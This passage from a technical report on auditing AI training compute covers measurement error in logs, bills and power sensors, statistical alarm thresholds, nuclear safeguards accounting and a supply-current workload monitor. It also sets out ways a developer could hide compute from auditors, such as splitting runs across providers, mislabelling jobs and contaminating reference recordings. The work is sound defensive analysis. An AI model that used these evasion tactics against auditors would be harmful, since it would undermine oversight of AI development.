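Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, found a separate fault in the software. They trained small models on an H100 and compared nvidia-smi's readings with those of a calibrated external meter. For single passes through the training data, the correlation was 0.64. In 39% of these passes, the tool had returned ten readings or fewer in about 12 seconds instead of ten per second. The correlation rose to 0.99 over a full training run, and also for single passes when they read Nvidia's software library directly instead of using the tool. A high correlation doesn't rule out a constant bias, though, since a sensor that always reads 10% high still has a correlation of 1.

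*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) still cites the 5% figure, drawing on Nvidia's documentation and an outside check. For short tasks, *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) relies on the chip's running total of energy, because one-second averages of power blur brief changes. AMD's chips have had less scrutiny. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) is, by its own account, among the first studies to compare sensors on and off the chip for AMD's MI250X and MI300.

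### Rack and site meters

Power readings from Meta's cluster of 83,000 GB200 chips are an example of constant bias on current hardware. Each rack's power supply reports its own power draw, and these reports were consistently too high. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, checked them by connecting an oscilloscope, which records rapid electrical changes, to the input of a rack. They also compared the total reported by several racks with the reading from a sensor in the panel that feeds them.

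The readings are too high, probably because of how the power supplies average them and because of a deliberate safety margin, since a low reading could lead operators to overload a circuit. At 36 chips per rack, the cluster has about 2,300 racks, and summing their readings doesn't reduce an error they all share. Meta corrects the error by taking the 70th percentile of each minute's readings, which best matched the panel sensors. An auditor would have to recheck that correction at another site.

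Meters may also disagree because they cover different equipment. At the Swiss cluster, the racks' power distribution units measured an average of 274.4 kilowatts during a benchmark in 2024. In 2025, at the same chip power limit, separate meters on the supply rails measured about 6% more, 291.9 kilowatts. Richart and colleagues attribute the increase to cooling fans and network equipment on the rails, different sampling rates, and noise in the rack readings. The 6% is not purely measurement error, because the university had also replaced faulty cooling pads between the two runs and the benchmark ran about 3% faster in 2025.

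A good meter is much more accurate than this. The one Kocher and colleagues used has a rated error of 0.07% of the reading plus 0.04% of its range. Electricity companies' meters for large customers are usually accurate to within 0.2% or 0.5%, the two common classes in the American standard ANSI C12.20.

The larger error comes from estimating how much of the metered electricity went to the chips. In Kocher and colleagues' machine, the sensors on the AI chips and main processors missed 783 watts when the machine was idle and 941 watts under a heavy processor load. *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) reports average errors of 28.5% to 44.2% in predictions of whole-system energy use based only on the AI chips' readings.

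An auditor measuring a whole site also has to subtract cooling and other overhead. Richart and colleagues put their data center's total consumption at 1.3 times that of its computers. An auditor who assumed 1.2 would overestimate the computers' share by 8%, many times the error of the utility meter. Cooling also varies with the weather, and they point out that outsiders can't check the ratio an operator declares. If the auditor uses that ratio, the estimate from the utility reading is no longer fully independent of the operator.

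Baker and colleagues therefore expect smaller errors from meters closer to the chips. But a few standard meters can cover a whole data center, while measuring each chip separately may require redesigning servers and installing thousands of devices.

| Record | Size of error | Does more data reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log | About 0.03% of a one-hour job from rounding; no limit for missing jobs | Rounding, yes; missing jobs, no |
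| Cloud metering | Up to 0.05% of a 90-day rental from hourly rounding; meter accuracy unpublished | No, because rounding only adds |
| Utilization in a training log | More than double the measured value in one case (Pedersen and colleagues) | No, someone has to correct the formula |
| Chip counters | Within 2 percentage points in controlled tests (Pedersen and colleagues) | Clock noise, yes; padding, no |
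| Chip power sensor | Mostly within 5% under steady load (Yang and colleagues) | More time, no; more chips, probably |
| Rack power supply | Consistently too high at Meta (Ardestani and colleagues) | No |
| Utility meter | 0.2–0.5% for the site; several percent or more for the computers alone | No, if the assumed overhead is wrong |

### From electricity to operations

A power reading doesn't show how many operations a chip has performed. Baker and colleagues describe how an auditor could estimate the number:

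operations = ∫ P(t) × E(t) dt

P(t) is the power at time t in watts, or joules per second, and E(t) is the number of operations the chip performs per joule. In practice, the auditor splits the period into short intervals, multiplies the power in each by its length to get the energy used, multiplies that by the operations per joule, and adds up the results. An H100 drawing 600 watts uses 2.16 million joules in an hour. If it runs at 40% of its peak speed, it performs about 6.6 × 10^11 operations per joule, or 1.4 × 10^18 in the hour.

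E is the hardest term to estimate because it depends on the type of work. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) measured almost 3,000 small training runs on six kinds of chip. An A100 processing one text sequence at a time spent most of its time waiting for memory and drew 189 watts on average at 0.4% utilization. With 128 sequences at a time, it drew 307 watts at 28.1% utilization. Power rose by less than two-thirds, but operations per joule rose roughly fortyfold.

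Enskat and Wiesner then fitted a straight line for each chip that predicts power from utilization, with an average error of about 10%. An auditor would have to use the line to estimate utilization from power, which makes the percentage error larger. On the A100, each percentage point of utilization adds about 4.5 watts, so a 10% error at 300 watts shifts the estimate by nearly 7 points. If utilization is 28%, that is an error of about a quarter. Fitting separate lines for each number format and number of sequences cut the error in predicted power to about 1%, but Enskat and Wiesner measured that error on the same data they used to fit the lines.

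Clock speed also affects how much work a chip does per joule. When Richart and colleagues lowered the power limit of their H100s from 700 to 450 watts, the chips ran slower but did 26% more operations per joule. Busy chips often reach their power limit and automatically lower their clock speed to stay within it. The power reading then stays almost flat even when the speed of the work changes.

Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) found in *Joule is FLOP* that moving data took 17.9% of the energy of a large matrix multiplication on Nvidia's B200. Their more efficient program did the same multiplication with 5.5% less energy in total.

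The number format can have a larger effect. *Characterizing GPU Energy Usage in Exascale-Ready Portable Science Applications* (2025) reports that less precise numbers saved 6–25% of the energy in one scientific program and 45% in another. In *Energy-Aware Performance Characterization of Kokkos Kernels Across Precision Levels* (2026), one task used 43.5% more energy with 64-bit numbers than with 32-bit, at almost the same chip temperature. Another task showed a 32.3% difference despite having no floating-point operations. Small timing shifts can cause one task's energy to be counted under the next, so short measurements need care.

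Even the values of the numbers a chip multiplies affect how much power it draws. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes an earlier test in which an A100 drew 67% more power multiplying matrices of random numbers than matrices of fixed values. A later study found differences of nearly 40%.

Temperature has a smaller effect in normal operation. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that Llama 3's training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. But temperature can bias a calibration. *Kareus* (2026), a system for reducing the energy use of training, lets the chip cool for five seconds between measurements so that one test doesn't heat the chip for the next.

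An auditor who knows the workload can do much better. Liu and colleagues predicted energy use on the B200 with an average error of 0.69%, but they needed detailed event counts from the chip. Baker and colleagues suggest that power readings might instead give a different possible number of operations for each workload, for example one for training and another for serving customers. The developer would then have to produce the results of one of those workloads.

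### Estimating training FLOP from outside the code

In 2026 a researcher tested how well an outsider could estimate training FLOP without seeing the code. The first trial used a Jetson Orin Nano, a single-board computer from Nvidia, and 21 short training jobs with models of different shapes. The researcher calculated the true number of operations in each job from the sizes of the matrices. For each of 200 random splits, the researcher then calibrated the estimate on 14 jobs and tested it on the other seven. The average error was 4.5%, with almost no bias toward high or low estimates, but in 59% of the splits at least one of the seven estimates was more than 10% off.

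The second trial used two linked V100s, data-center chips that Nvidia introduced in 2017. The researcher ran 88 configurations ten times each and again held back a third of them for testing. The estimate used three signals: the chips' power, the share of time their memory was active and the traffic between them. The formula subtracts the energy that didn't go into computation:

FLOP = (energy above idle − energy for memory traffic − energy for traffic between chips − overhead) ÷ energy per FLOP

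| Estimate | Median error |
|---|---|
| Formula with all three signals | 15.1% |
| Formula with power and memory activity | 15.1% |
| Formula with power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network with all three signals | 10.4% |

One possible reason the formula did better with less information is that the memory signal was crude. It recorded how often the memory was active, and the researcher converted this into bytes by assuming the memory ran at full speed whenever it was active. Another is that computation, memory traffic and traffic between chips tend to rise together during training, which makes it hard to separate their energy use with a linear formula. Liu and colleagues had the same problem on the B200 and added tests that exercise one part of the chip at a time. When signals overlap this much, a formula can fit the calibration jobs well and still do worse on new ones. The experiment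 didn't show which explanation was right.

The neural network used all three signals, plus the job's length and ratios between the signals. Its lower error suggests the extra signals may be useful in a way a linear formula can't capture. But the researcher didn't report results for a network that used power alone, so the improvement could also come from the network's greater flexibility.

All three signals came through Nvidia's software, so a fault there could distort all of them. The results also leave out most of the power sensors' constant error, because calibration and testing used the same two chips. If both sensors read 5% high, the calibrated energy per FLOP would also be 5% high and the errors would cancel, but they might not cancel with other chips.

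For a single training run, the 10.4% error may behave more like a bias than random error. If the error depends on the model's shape, which normally stays the same throughout a run, measuring for longer won't remove it. The V100 is also an old chip, and these were short jobs on random data, so the results may not carry over to large clusters of current chips.

When the researcher instead designed jobs to mislead the estimate, the median error rose to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. An error that large would make a training run of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP appear to be right at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

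## Deciding when a difference is too large to ignore

In the running example, the cloud provider's bill exceeds the developer's log by 700,000 GPU-hours, or 3.2%. Investigating every gap of this size may waste a lot of time on ordinary errors, but ignoring them all gives developers room to hide work. To choose a cut-off, the auditor first has to estimate how much two records are likely to differ when both are kept honestly.

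### Testing one pair of records

Call the bill a and the log b, so that the discrepancy is d = a − b. Each record has a *standard error* (SE), which is the typical size of its error. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the discrepancy is:

SE(d) = √(SE(a)² + SE(b)²)

An alarm sounds when d, in either direction, is larger than a chosen multiple of SE(d).

If each record still has a 1% error after both sides have matched their dates and scope, the errors are 216,000 GPU-hours for the bill and 209,000 for the log. The formula gives a combined error of about 300,000 GPU-hours, or 1.4% of the bill. This is less than 2% because independent errors often partly cancel. The formula doesn't hold if the errors tend to rise and fall together, for example because both records come from the same scheduler log.

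The 3.2% gap is therefore 2.3 standard errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, honestly kept records differ by at least this much about 2% of the time. That is suspicious, but the gap is below a common threshold of three standard errors, which is 4.2% here.

This result depends heavily on the assumed 1% error in each record. If the error were 0.5%, the same gap would be 4.7 standard errors and would easily set off the alarm. At 2%, it would be only 1.2 standard errors, which is unremarkable.

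When one record is much less accurate than the other, its error determines the threshold. Suppose the auditor compares the developer's reported 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP with an estimate from electricity use that has a standard error of 10%. Even if the developer's figure were perfect, a threshold of three standard errors would be 30%, or about 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

A developer that knows the threshold also knows how much compute it can hide. In the running example, 4.2% of the bill is about 0.9 million GPU-hours in 90 days, or 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilization. With 100,000 chips and the same percentage errors, it would be 9 million GPU-hours and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a developer could hide the training of a model that the law covers without being flagged. Baker and colleagues want declared work to account for a high fraction of a developer's compute, and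 at this scale nearly 96% is not high enough.

### False alarms and missed anomalies

A *false alarm* occurs when ordinary errors push the gap over the threshold even though nothing is wrong. A *missed anomaly* is a real problem that leaves the gap below the threshold. With the same records, a higher threshold reduces false alarms but causes more missed anomalies.

| Threshold | Gap that triggers it | False alarms among honest comparisons | Chance of missing 700,000 hidden GPU-hours | Chance of missing 1.4 million |
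|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard errors | 2.8% | 4.6% | 37% | 0.4% |
| 3 standard errors | 4.2% | 0.27% | 75% | 5% |

If the hidden amount exactly equals the threshold, the auditor has only a 50% chance of catching it, because the errors are as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. With the threshold set at three standard errors, the auditor has a 95% chance of catching the developer only if the hidden amount is at least about 1.4 million GPU-hours, or 6.5% of the bill.

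The false-alarm rate also differs from the chance that a particular alarm is false. Suppose an auditor makes 1,000 comparisons like this one, and in ten of them the developer has hidden 700,000 GPU-hours. At two standard errors, the auditor can expect about 45 false alarms and six real ones, so only about one alarm in eight is real. At three standard errors, the auditor can expect about three false alarms and two or three real ones. Each alarm is much more credible, but the auditor misses seven or eight of the ten cases of hidden work.

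The right threshold depends on what happens when a difference exceeds it. Two standard errors may be enough to justify requesting maintenance logs, but a public accusation should require much stronger evidence.

### Comparing the records every week

Suppose the auditor compares the records every week and each week's figures have independent 1% errors. Averaging 13 weekly gaps reduces the standard error from 1.4% to 0.39%, since 1.4 ÷ √13 ≈ 0.39. Three standard errors is then about 1.2%, so the amount of work that could be hidden falls from 0.9 million GPU-hours to about 0.25 million. The 3.2% gap would be more than eight standard errors.

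The improvement comes from errors cancelling. If weekly errors are independent, they also cancel in the quarterly totals, so the auditor would find the same gap by comparing those totals. Weekly comparisons mainly let the auditor notice a problem sooner and see when it began.

If the 1% error is instead a constant bias, averaging achieves nothing and the threshold stays at 4.2%.

Real records probably have both kinds of error. Suppose each has a random weekly error of 0.8% and a constant bias of 0.6%, which combine to 1%. After 13 weeks, the threshold for the average gap falls to 2.7%. It can't fall below about 2.5%, because averaging doesn't reduce the bias. An auditor therefore needs to know how much of the error changes from week to week before relying on repeated comparisons.

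### Adding up small gaps

A *cumulative-sum test*, or cusum, looks for small gaps that persist. Instead of judging each week separately, the auditor keeps a running score:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + this week's gap − 0.5)

The gap is measured in standard errors, and the alarm sounds when the score passes 5. Subtracting 0.5 each week keeps the score near zero when the gaps are only noise. A second score tracks gaps in the other direction. If the running example had a steady weekly gap of 2.3 standard errors, the score would be 1.8 after one week, 3.6 after two and 5.4 after three. The alarm would sound in the third week, although no weekly gap had exceeded three standard errors.

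An online statistics textbook, in *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, gives the average number of readings before each kind of test sounds an alarm. With one reading a week and a standard error of 1.4%, its figures become:

| Steady gap | Average weeks to an alarm, testing each week at 3 standard errors | Average weeks to an alarm with a cusum |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
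| 0.7% | 155 | 38 |
| 1.4% | 44 | 10 |
| 2.8% | 6 | 4 |
| 4.2% | 2 | 2.6 |

The cusum detects a steady gap of 1.4% about four times as fast as the other test, with fewer false alarms. It is slightly slower to detect large gaps, so people often run both tests together, according to the textbook.

The 0.5 determines which gaps the test finds fastest. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that the best value is half the gap the auditor most wants to catch. For a gap of that size, no other test with the same average time between false alarms detects it sooner on average.

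After dealing with a problem, an auditor can start the score at 2.5 instead of zero to find out sooner if the problem persists. This shortens the average time to detect a 1.4% gap from about ten weeks to six, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 weeks to 430.

A cusum also adds up constant bias. If the provider's meter always reads 1.4% high, the alarm will sound after about ten weeks on average, even if the developer has hidden nothing. The auditor could subtract a baseline, the average gap from an earlier period. But if the developer was already hiding work then, the baseline would include the hidden work.

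### The cost of many comparisons

An auditor who makes 1,000 comparisons and flags differences larger than three standard errors should expect about three false alarms, even though the false-alarm rate for each comparison is only 0.27%. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 93%.

To keep that chance to 1%, the auditor would have to raise the threshold to about 4.4 standard errors. The gap needed for an alarm would rise from 4.2% to 6.2%, and the amount of work that could be hidden in the running example would rise from 0.9 million to 1.3 million GPU-hours. It may be better to keep the lower threshold and repeat the comparison with new data wherever there is an alarm. Two false alarms in a row are very unlikely if the errors are random, although a constant bias would produce the same alarm again.

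Extra comparisons may still be worthwhile if they divide the cluster into smaller parts. The missing 700,000 GPU-hours equal 324 chips running continuously for 90 days. Suppose the auditor divides the 10,000 chips into ten blocks of 1,000 and the error in each block is still about 1%. If all 324 chips are in one block, that block has a 32% gap, far larger than the error. Ten comparisons raise the chance of a false alarm only to about 2.7%. But a developer that knows about the blocks can spread the hidden work evenly, so that each block has the same 3.2% gap as the whole cluster.

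### Finding out which record is wrong

Comparing two records can reveal an error without showing which record is wrong. The bill may exceed the developer's log by 700,000 GPU-hours because the developer left jobs out of the log, or because the provider charged for machines it never supplied. Both errors produce the same d, so a more sensitive test doesn't distinguish them.

A third record can help. Suppose the auditor obtains a count of 21.5 million GPU-hours, also with an independent 1% error, from electricity meters that show when each server was running. This count differs from the bill by 100,000 GPU-hours, or 0.3 standard errors, and from the log by 600,000, or 2.0 standard errors. This suggests that the log is too low, but the evidence is still not strong, because the log differs from the average of the bill and the meter count by 2.5 standard errors, only slightly more than the original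 2.3.

The third record has to be accurate enough to distinguish between the other two. If the meter count had an error of 5%, which is more than a million GPU-hours, it would be compatible with both. The third record also has to be independent, since two records containing the same copied mistake can make a correct one look wrong.

Over many weeks, a third record can also show how noisy each of the three is. Let V(ab) be the variance of the weekly gaps between records a and b, meaning the square of their typical spread around the average. If the three records have independent errors, the random error of the first is:

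SE(a)² = (V(ab) + V(ac) − V(bc)) ÷ 2

Suppose the gaps between the bill and the log have a spread of 1.4%, and the gaps between the meter count and each of the other two have a spread of 3.2%. The formula gives errors of about 1% each for the bill and the log, and about 3% for the meter count. An auditor could use these estimates to replace the assumed 1% with a measured value. They would not reveal a constant bias, because a constant adds nothing to the spread.

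If no third record exists, each record's own history may help show which one is wrong. Rajagopal, Nguyen and colleagues (2010), in *Simultaneous Sequential Detection of Multiple Interacting Faults*, studied this problem in networks of sensors that can fail but still report plausible readings. Each sensor has its own evidence, such as a comparison with its past readings or with a reference sensor known to work. Neighbouring sensors also share a comparison, which changes as soon as either one fails. A test that relied only on the shared comparison could attribute one sensor's failure to its working neighbour.

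Their method tests each sensor using its own data and a comparison with its neighbour, for as long as the neighbour seems to work. Once the test finds that one sensor has failed, it judges the other only by its own data. In their mathematical analysis, when the limit on false alarms is very strict, the average delay in detecting a failure is roughly inversely proportional to the information in each new observation. If the comparison is as informative as a sensor's own data, using it can cut the delay by up to half for the sensor that fails first. A more obvious method, which calculates the probability of failure from all the evidence at once, had no such advantage over ignoring the comparison.

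An auditor could check a compute log for missing ranges of job numbers, and check the bill by running a job of known length and seeing what the provider charges. If the log has a missing range, the difference between the log and the bill is no longer evidence about the bill, and the auditor has to judge the bill by the test job.

### The precedent of nuclear material accounting

Nuclear inspectors have used tests like these for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, and its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) sets out the arithmetic. The central quantity is *material unaccounted for*, or MUF:

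MUF = (opening stock + additions) − (removals + closing stock)

If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg, ships 480 kg and measures 117 kg at the end, its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. Inspectors combine the measurement errors in all four terms to get the standard error of MUF. They check whether the 3 kg falls within two or three standard errors of zero, depending on how many false alarms they are willing to accept. Jaech's *Control Charts for MUF's* describes two standard errors as common practice. The IAEA chooses the false-alarm rate before running the test, generally around 1%.

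The IAEA treats countable items differently from loose material. Where a plant only stores or moves whole items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and inspectors investigate any other result. Where workers dissolve, mix or grind material, inspectors expect some difference. A similar distinction would be useful for compute. An inventory of chips is a count, so a missing rack needs an explanation however small its share of the total. An estimate of FLOP from electricity use is more like a measurement of loose material. GPU-hours are in between, because both sides can count them almost exactly but may have to estimate idle time or lost jobs to reconcile their totals. An auditor who finds good records of idle time and lost jobs should assume an error much smaller than 1%.

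Comparing a bill with a log is like calculating the *shipper/receiver difference* in nuclear material accounting. In the IAEA's example, the sender of a drum declares 100 kg and the receiver measures 95 kg, a difference of 5 kg. Inspectors test this difference against its standard error and add up such differences over several periods to look for a trend.

Inspectors also measure some of the material themselves and compare the results with the plant operator's figures. These *operator–inspector differences* can reveal false records that the operator's balance can't. Suppose an operator removes 10 kg but records it as still in storage. The operator's balance shows nothing missing, but if the inspectors measure the containers and find 10 kg less, their version of the balance shows the loss.

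The IAEA calls this method of concealment "diversion into D", where D is the overall difference that inspectors estimate from their sample. It distinguishes this from "diversion into MUF", in which the operator keeps truthful records and relies on measurement error to mask the loss. A developer could hide a training run in either way. It could leave the run out of its log and let the missing hours pass as part of the ordinary gap between the log and the bill, or it could log the run under a false label. The false label would leave no gap in GPU-hours, so the auditor would have to inspect the job to find it.

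Inspectors can't measure everything, so the IAEA has a formula for the number of items to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

In this formula, N is the number of items, β is the accepted chance of finding nothing, and D is the smallest number of items an operator would have to falsify to hide the amount in question. Suppose the developer's log has 2,000 jobs of equal size, about 10,450 GPU-hours each. To hide 700,000 GPU-hours, the developer would have to falsify at least 67 entries. The auditor would have to inspect 68 jobs for a 90% chance of selecting at least one falsified entry, or 21 for a 50% chance.

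This assumes that inspecting a false entry always exposes it and that all jobs are the same size. A real developer could put all the hidden work into one large job. Dean and Larsen's proposal to sample projects with probability proportional to their compute would reduce that problem.

The IAEA also warns about "MUF tuners", entries such as waste, discarded material and nuclear loss that an operator can adjust to produce a convenient MUF if nobody verifies them. A developer could use entries for idle machines and failed jobs in compute records the same way. For example, it could reduce a suspicious 3.2% gap to 1% by claiming more idle time than it had.

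### The limits at large plants

Inspectors need good estimates of measurement error to judge whether a difference is too large to ignore. The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) lists the levels of error that a typical plant laboratory or inspection should be able to achieve. The agency bases them on more than 30 years of paired measurements by operators and inspectors, which outside experts then review. Auditors of AI compute have no comparable collection.

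The list separates random errors from systematic ones, which are constant biases. A platform scale, for example, has a target of 0.05% for each, or 0.07% combined. At a meeting in 2010, some experts objected to this split because laboratories normally report one overall uncertainty. The agency's evaluators explained that they need both figures to calculate the error of a total, in which only random errors cancel. The group agreed to keep the two columns and add a third for the combined error.

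The IAEA has a set of expected errors for whole plants, dating from the 1970s. They range from 0.2% for uranium enrichment to 1% for plutonium reprocessing, in which a plant recovers plutonium from used reactor fuel. Separate stores of scrap and waste are much harder to measure, with expected errors of 4% for scrap and 25% for waste.

Even 1% can be a lot of plutonium. The IAEA's *significant quantity*, roughly the amount from which someone could make a nuclear weapon, is 8 kg. Applying the 1% error to the annual throughput of three plants gives:

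| Plant | Plutonium in a year | Standard error at 1% | Three standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAK, a small German plant | About 300 kg | 3 kg | 9 kg |
| Tokai, Japan, in 2004 | 259 kg | 2.6 kg | 7.8 kg |
| Rokkasho, Japan, as designed | About 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 240 kg |

The figure for WAK comes from the US laboratory PNNL, the one for Tokai from *Data*, a page by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC, and the one for Rokkasho from the Japanese nuclear encyclopedia ATOMICA (2007). At the two small plants, WAK and Tokai, a yearly test has a threshold of roughly one significant quantity. At Rokkasho, the threshold is 30 times that, although the percentage error is the same.

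Better instruments help but may not be enough. The IAEA says it has never revised the expected errors from the 1970s, so they reflect what operators could achieve then. Even if the error at Rokkasho were only 0.1%, three standard errors would still be 24 kg, or three significant quantities.

Small plants can have the same problem over a longer period. CNIC points out that yearly amounts below one significant quantity can add up to more than one. Suppose someone removed 7 kg a year from a plant like Tokai, just under the yearly threshold of 7.8 kg, for a total of 35 kg over five years. If the yearly errors were independent, the five-year threshold would be about 17 kg, and inspectors would almost certainly notice the loss. If the errors were a constant bias, the threshold would be 39 kg, and inspectors would probably miss it.

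These limits led to a long dispute over whether inspectors could monitor large plants at all. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in 1990 that they couldn't, because technical and political obstacles kept the IAEA from meeting its own detection goals at large plants that process plutonium.

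By then, planning for Rokkasho had already raised the question. *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* recounts that when talks on the plant's safeguards began in 1988, nobody had a model or guidelines for one so large. Five countries with reprocessing technology, the IAEA and the European inspectorate Euratom spent the next several years on the problem. ATOMICA reports that they reached a more optimistic conclusion in 1992: inspectors could meet the goals by combining existing techniques. The plan for Rokkasho therefore added process monitoring, automatic data collection and much more frequent balances to the traditional accounts.

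More frequent balances mainly help detect sudden losses. If Rokkasho could close its books every month with the same 1% error, each balance would cover about 670 kg and three standard errors would be 20 kg. Inspectors could detect the removal of 30 kg at once within weeks, whereas a yearly test would probably miss it. But someone who removed 10 kg every month would stay below the monthly threshold and take 120 kg in a year. If the monthly errors were independent, the threshold for the yearly total would be about 70 kg, so a cumulative test should catch this. If the error were a constant bias, the threshold would still be 240 kg, and the 120 kg loss would fall below it.

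In *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting*, Burr and Hamada (2013) included both random and systematic errors when they compared a yearly cumulative test with more frequent single-period and cusum tests.

CNIC reports that the Japanese government answers critics of the accounts by saying that inspectors also use surveillance and seals, which don't depend on weighing plutonium. A camera or a broken seal can show that someone opened a container even if the missing amount is far too small to affect the yearly balance. Auditors of a 100,000-chip cluster would similarly need evidence about particular machines and jobs as well as the totals, because the accepted gap is large enough to cover the training of a model above the EU threshold.

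## What comparisons have caught, and what has not been tested

Two records with similar totals can still disagree about when the work happened, where it ran or what kind of work it was, and these details may reveal more than the difference between the totals. Researchers have tested such comparisons mostly on single chips, in simulations and on paid model services.

### Patterns that take two records to see

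In the running example, the bill exceeds the developer's log by 700,000 GPU-hours over 90 days. If both sides' daily figures show that the whole gap falls within 20 days, the developer was paying during that time for about 1,460 chips missing from its log, which looks like a separate job. A gap spread evenly over the 90 days would fit idle time or spare machines better.

A log can also show more work than the electricity use supports. Suppose a developer logs 240,000 GPU-hours of safety research, on 1,000 H100s for ten days. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that a busy H100 and its share of the server draw about one kilowatt, so the job should use about 240 megawatt-hours. If the rack meters recorded only 90 megawatt-hours, the chips probably didn't do all the work in the log. The developer may have invented part of it to make its share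 of safety research look larger, or the job may have spent most of its time waiting for data.

Electricity use without logged work is suspicious too. The power entering a branch of the grid should equal the power recorded by the meters further down, apart from small losses, so an unexplained remainder suggests an undeclared load. Parshall estimates that 16 H100s with their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. In meter data from the Caltech campus, a load of that size would be five to seven times the typical noise, even during the day. The Canadian utility BC Hydro used this kind of comparison to find illegal cannabis farms and, by Parshall's account, cut annual power theft by more than 80%.

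If a developer gives a job a false label, the GPU-hours in its log still match those on the provider's bill. Suppose the developer logs a week of work on 2,000 chips as serving customers, but a fast power meter shows the power draw of all 2,000 chips rising and falling together about once a second. Chips in a training run typically compute at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so this pattern fits training better than serving customers.

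A bill can list more tokens than the customer received. Suppose a customer's software counts 80 million tokens of replies in a month, but the bill lists 100 million output tokens. The other 20 million may be hidden reasoning that the seller charges for, or the seller may have made them up.

A training run's total compute is harder to find when it is split among several providers. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of it at each of three cloud companies. Each company bills for about 4.2 million H100 GPU-hours, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilization, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The developer's log for each site matches that site's bill, so none of the three comparisons shows a discrepancy. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) warns that customers might also use several accounts or clusters. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead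 Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) points out that detecting a split run depends on each provider recognising training on its own chips. Even then, someone has to have all three bills and know that they are for the same model.

### Checking declared work against a chip's supply current

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests whether an auditor can use the electric current a chip draws to catch an operator's false declaration of what the chip is doing. The auditor doesn't trust the operator and owns a sensor on the chip's power cable. To check the declaration against the sensor's trace, the auditor also needs a reference recording of the current during permitted work.

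The sensor was a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and detects changes in its current. Kimpson clamped it to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours in 62 runs, using a language model with 168 million parameters. The permitted work was idling and two stages of inference: *prefill*, when the model reads a prompt, and *decode*, when it generates the reply. The prohibited work was training, either undisguised or disguised in one of five ways. Broadly, the disguises mixed training with inference or changed the training's timing or power use.

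The method cuts the trace into five-second windows and calculates 25 features of each, which describe the rhythm of the current but not its strength. An algorithm called an isolation forest then learns what windows of permitted work look like, without needing any examples of AI training. It repeatedly splits the data at random and gives a high anomaly score to windows that are isolated after only a few splits. Kimpson set the threshold at the score that 5% of windows exceeded in separate recordings of permitted work. The alarm starts when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

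It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training behind all five disguises. Kimpson also ran it continuously over a day of recordings, with training episodes of five seconds to four minutes hidden between stretches of inference. It detected all 188 episodes that the recordings captured in full, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

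The low number of false alarms is weak evidence that they are rare during inference, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. The one alarm came during that idle time. The chip ran inference for less than half an hour, all of it decode, without an alarm. A test that short is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as six an hour during decode.

The 188 episodes also did not include the hardest disguise, in which training runs at the same time as inference rather than alternating with it. Kimpson tested this disguise only on the recordings used to develop the method. The algorithm flagged every window, but the lowest score was 0.658, against a threshold of 0.629. In a resampling test, the threshold ranged as high as 0.641.

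An alarm means only that the chip's work differed from what the operator declared. The alarm was on 99.8% of the time when the chip ran ordinary, undeclared calculations unrelated to AI. The algorithm also flagged a training run that discarded every update and so left the model unchanged. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which gives inspectors a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a violation.

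### When the reference recording is wrong

Kimpson then changed the reference recordings to see how the method would fail. One version contained only decode. With that version, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Such a monitor is useless, but the auditor can see that something is wrong, which Kimpson calls a loud failure.

In a silent failure, the monitor misses training and raises no alarms during permitted work. This happened when the algorithm learned only from decode but Kimpson used idle recordings to set the threshold. Idling looked unusual to the algorithm, so those recordings raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes. This could happen without anyone cheating if an inspector forgot to use a recording for both training the algorithm and setting the threshold.

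A dishonest operator can make the monitor fail silently by training while the auditor makes the reference recordings. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the threshold completely hid the hardest disguise. If the recordings that the algorithm learns from include training, the monitor can also miss later training, because the algorithm treats it as permitted work.

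The auditor can test a monitor by running known training on the chip. This would expose the inspector's mistake, because the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of open training instead of all of it. It wouldn't expose the operator's contamination of the threshold recordings, because that monitor still flagged more than 99% of open training while missing the disguised kind. The test therefore has to include training disguised in ways similar to those that worry the auditor. This loses part of the method's appeal, which was that the auditor didn't have to anticipate disguises.

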